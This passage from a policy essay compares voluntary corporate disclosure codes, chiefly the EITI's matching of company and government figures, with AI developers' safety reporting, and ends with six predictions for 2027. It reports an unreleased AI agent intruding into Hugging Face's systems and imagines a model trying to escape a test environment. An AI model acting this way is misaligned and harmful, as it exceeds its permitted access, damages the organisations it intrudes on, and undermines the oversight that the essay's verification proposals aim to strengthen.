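But a company with a strong reputation may stay silent because it feels no need to prove itself. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) cites studies in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not disclose them. This could partly explain why Anthropic's Hiroshima report is short.

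### Where the theory breaks down

The main problem in the Global Compact, the early years of Responsible Care and the Hiroshima reports was a lack of proof of companies' claims. Companies assessed themselves under all three, so a careless company could give the same answer as a careful one.

Cost matters more in the European disinformation code and in developers' promises to governments, where companies withdrew or weakened commitments when keeping them might become expensive.

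Readers of GRI reports often did not notice what companies left out. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing one model's low lifetime cost. A suspicious customer would ask about the charts the salesman did not show. But readers of a long sustainability report may not know that anything is missing, and GRI's old grades rewarded companies for the number of questions they answered. The OECD Guidelines had a similar problem in Germany, where Trovicor benefited from staying silent.

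The Hugging Face breach shows that the theory also depends on outsiders knowing that a company has something to disclose. In the example, everyone knows that each developer has a score. In June 2026, nobody outside OpenAI knew about the warning signs, so nobody could hold its silence against it. A developer can also avoid having a bad result to hide by skipping a test for dangerous abilities. Jin and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which sellers choose not to test their products because customers might later demand the results.

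Disclosure improved when outsiders put the same specific questions to several organisations, as they did for the Foundation Model Transparency Index and version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire.

### Matching two sets of accounts

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), launched in 2003, checks reports differently. Governments, rather than companies, join it. Oil, gas and mining companies in a member country report what they paid the government, the government reports what it received, and an independent administrator compares the figures.

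If a company reports paying $100 million in royalties and the treasury reports receiving $92 million, either someone has made a mistake or $8 million is missing. The company has no reason to hide a payment it made, and it does not control the treasury's books.

The British accounts for 2024 show how closely the figures can match. The government reported net receipts of £5.39 billion. UK EITI left out £157.7 million, including money from companies that did not take part. It compared the remaining £5.23 billion with the companies' own figures and found a difference of £31.

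Elsewhere the reports have exposed much larger sums. Fenton Villar, in *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*, cites nearly $10 billion in missing tax and royalty payments in Nigeria. Bakare (2025), in *NEITI Reveals Recovery Of $4.85Bn From $8.26Bn Disclosures In 2021 Report*, reports that the country's EITI body says the government has recovered more than $4.85 billion of the $8.26 billion identified in the body's 2021 report. But the Nigerian newspaper Leadership reports that companies still owed the oil regulator more than $6 billion in royalties and gas-flaring penalties in August 2024.

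EITI's *From resources to revenues* describes how the data in Madagascar showed that more than $12 million in revenue from one mine had never reached the local authorities. The government then tightened its rules. By EITI's own account, reports from Cameroon and Liberia uncovered suspicious transactions and led to investigations.

Matching the two sets of figures cannot show whether a company paid what it should have. If a corrupt minister agrees to a very low royalty and the company pays exactly that amount, the figures will still match. EITI has therefore required member countries since 2021 to publish new extraction contracts, so that outsiders can estimate what the government ought to receive.

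### What EITI has changed

The evidence that EITI reduces corruption is mixed. *Has the EITI been successful?*, from the Norwegian anti-corruption centre U4, reviews 50 evaluations. It concludes that EITI has spread the norm of transparency and got countries to publish reports, but finds little evidence of a general fall in corruption. The reviewers left out EITI's own annual progress reports, partly because EITI rarely admits failure in them. They examined a third of these reports, in which EITI had rated two results as mixed and all the others as successes.

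Fenton Villar is more optimistic. The study compares changes in corruption scores between member countries and non-members, giving more weight to non-members that resembled the members at the start. Scores improved more among members, especially those that fully met EITI's standard. But a reforming government might both meet the standard and fight corruption in other ways, and the scores measure how corrupt people think a country is. An earlier comparison by Sovacool and colleagues, using a different index, found no significant effect.

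Voconiq and Square Circle's *Independent Evaluation of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (2022) found few examples of EITI reports explicitly revealing corruption. It also found less evidence of change in companies than in governments. Some people told the evaluators that many companies treated the initiative as a compliance exercise. But the evaluators concluded that in many countries neither the data nor the discussions about it would exist without EITI.

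3ie's *The effect of transparency and accountability interventions in the extractive sector* (2020) found only 20 studies that met its criteria, and half of its impact evaluations concerned EITI. The evidence that matching produces reliable figures is stronger than the evidence that reliable figures change what companies do.

### A second set of figures for AI

A government institute could produce the second set of figures by running the same tests as the developer. Suppose a developer reports that its model tried to leave a test environment in 2 of 500 trials, while the institute counts 31 of 500 with the same model and instructions. The developer would have to explain the difference, but the difference would not prove dishonesty, because a small change in the set-up can alter the result.

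The US Commerce Department already has testing agreements with three developers. The public would benefit only if the department published its results, or at least said whether they matched the developer's.

Governments could also match reports of the same incident. A company that finds an AI agent in its systems could report the intrusion to a public office, and so could the agent's developer. Hugging Face did not know whose model had broken in, so officials would have had to ask every developer with agents running at the time. A developer that falsely denied involvement would be taking a serious risk, because investigators might later trace the attack to its computers.

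Data-centre operators could also use their records of computing power to list large training runs. Officials could compare the list with a developer's risk assessments and ask about any run without one. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon own many of their data centres, so both sets of records would sometimes come from the same company.

These checks have the same limit as EITI's. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) note that a model's behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict its behaviour after release. Two laboratories could get the same reassuring result from a test that measures the wrong thing.

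### Advantages AI has over the older industries

Few companies develop frontier AI, so it is easier to notice when one does not report. Researchers can also open an account with most leading developers and try to repeat a claimed result the same day, whereas the residents of Odisha could not test POSCO's proposed steel plant in advance.

This advantage applies mainly to released models, so reports are easiest to check for the models that outsiders can already examine. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had not been released.

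Governments are also large customers and, as Bogen and colleagues suggest, could favour developers with good Hiroshima reports. Developers that did not report could then lose government contracts. Canada set a small precedent by withdrawing trade support from companies that ignore complaints. The threat would be weaker if a government depended on a developer it could not easily replace.

### Where the comparison is too hopeful

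Some safety information is dangerous to publish. A chemical company can report how many tonnes of a pollutant it releases without helping anyone make a weapon, but a full account of how an AI model helped to design a pathogen might help someone make one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's promise to publish relevant evaluations while limiting "information hazards" and protecting commercially sensitive information. If Microsoft leaves out a result, readers cannot tell whether it did so for safety or commercial reasons. A government laboratory could receive the full result and tell the public whether the omission was justified.

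Models also change too fast for yearly reports to keep up. The OECD requires Hiroshima participants to report at least every 12 months. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it more than triples in a year, so a report on last year's agents may reveal little about current ones. The OECD can ask for additional submissions between reports, and doing so after major releases would help.

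The worst AI risks have no past record, which is perhaps the hardest problem. Researchers who studied Responsible Care could count 304 serious accidents, but nobody has a comparable list of AI catastrophes. A developer that rates its risk as "low" therefore cannot show that similar ratings have proved accurate.

Companies seem to write most about familiar risks. Saeri and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Companies have long faced laws against discrimination, so the gap may reflect what their lawyers tell them to mention. The study left out several leading unlisted developers, and the team collected most documents before the July breach.

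### Do voluntary codes lead to law?

Supporters of voluntary codes argue that they can lead to law, as companies experiment with reporting, researchers learn which questions work, and legislators make the best ones compulsory. Saeri and colleagues see this pattern in climate reporting. Companies first reported inconsistently, then in 2017 an international task force recommended a common format, which later became part of international sustainability standards. They also cite a study in which British companies cut their emissions by about 8%, compared with similar European companies, after Britain required them to report. However, Britain introduced that rule in 2013, before the common format existed, so the study is better evidence for the value of compulsory reporting than for the claim that codes lead to law.

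California's frontier AI law is a clearer example of voluntary practice becoming law, because it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several had already done voluntarily. The European disinformation code also began as a purely voluntary document in 2018 and became a benchmark for regulators in 2025.

Critics reply that companies and governments also use codes to avoid law, as they tried to do with the OECD Guidelines and Responsible Care. The Guidelines are still voluntary for companies after 50 years. Lawmakers can later narrow even a law that grew out of voluntary reporting, as the EU did with its sustainability rules in 2026.

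The White House Accord fits both arguments. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

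A code seems most likely to help legislators if it leaves them something to copy, such as a standard question or a type of document. The Hiroshima questionnaire and the developers' safety frameworks both do this. Whether legislators use them depends more on politics, especially on whether an accident creates demand for a law. It is therefore reasonable to improve the questionnaire now in case legislators copy it, but the argument that codes lead to law is a poor reason to postpone legislation.

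### Six predictions

These predictions apply the record of the older codes to AI. The percentages are rough judgements from a small number of cases.

1. By 30 June 2027, at least five of the six companies in the White House Accord will have confirmed that they have an outside auditor, but no more than one will have published an auditor's report that identifies a failed control. Most Global Compact members file their reports, and most leading developers published safety frameworks by the Seoul deadline or soon after, because outsiders can see when a document is missing. Responsible Care's audits, however, produced certificates and little public detail. The Accord's controls are supposed to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a failure would be embarrassing so soon after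 the July breach. Confidence: 75%.

2. By the end of 2027, neither Meta nor xAI will have filed a Hiroshima report. Most of the largest multinationals never joined the Global Compact, and X left the disinformation code without losing much. The OECD (2026) designed version 2.0 with a particular focus on small and medium-sized companies, so the number of reports could grow a great deal without either developer taking part. A large government contract that required a report would probably change their minds. Confidence: 65%.

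3. By the end of 2027, no Hiroshima report from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft will contain a numerical result from a test for dangerous abilities or misalignment that the company has not already published elsewhere. The questionnaire does not ask for such results, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave any in its first report. Boiral's mining and energy companies left out most of their harmful events even though GRI did ask about them. Confidence: 85%.

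4. By the end of 2027, shortly before outside audits become compulsory in Illinois, at least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI will have removed a commitment from their safety frameworks or added a new condition to one. Platforms cut their commitments under the disinformation code by 31% before auditors could examine them, and four of these five developers have already weakened their promises to pause. The prediction will fail if the companies decide that further changes would attract too much criticism. Confidence: 80%.

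5. In most cases that become public in 2027 of a developer's AI system entering another organisation's computers without permission, the first public account will come from the victim, an outside researcher or a journalist. The prediction counts only if there are at least three such cases. Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI did, and researchers exposed the German wiki episode. But OpenAI has since promised rules for disclosing misalignment, and Anthropic's report on its missing filters shows that a developer may speak first. Confidence: 60%.

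6. By the end of 2027, the US Congress will not have passed a law that requires all six Accord companies to have outside safety audits. The OECD Guidelines never became binding on companies, and the disinformation code took seven years to gain legal weight. California moved much faster, making safety frameworks compulsory about two years after the first developers published them. An AI accident that killed people would be the most likely reason for this prediction to fail. Confidence: 80%.
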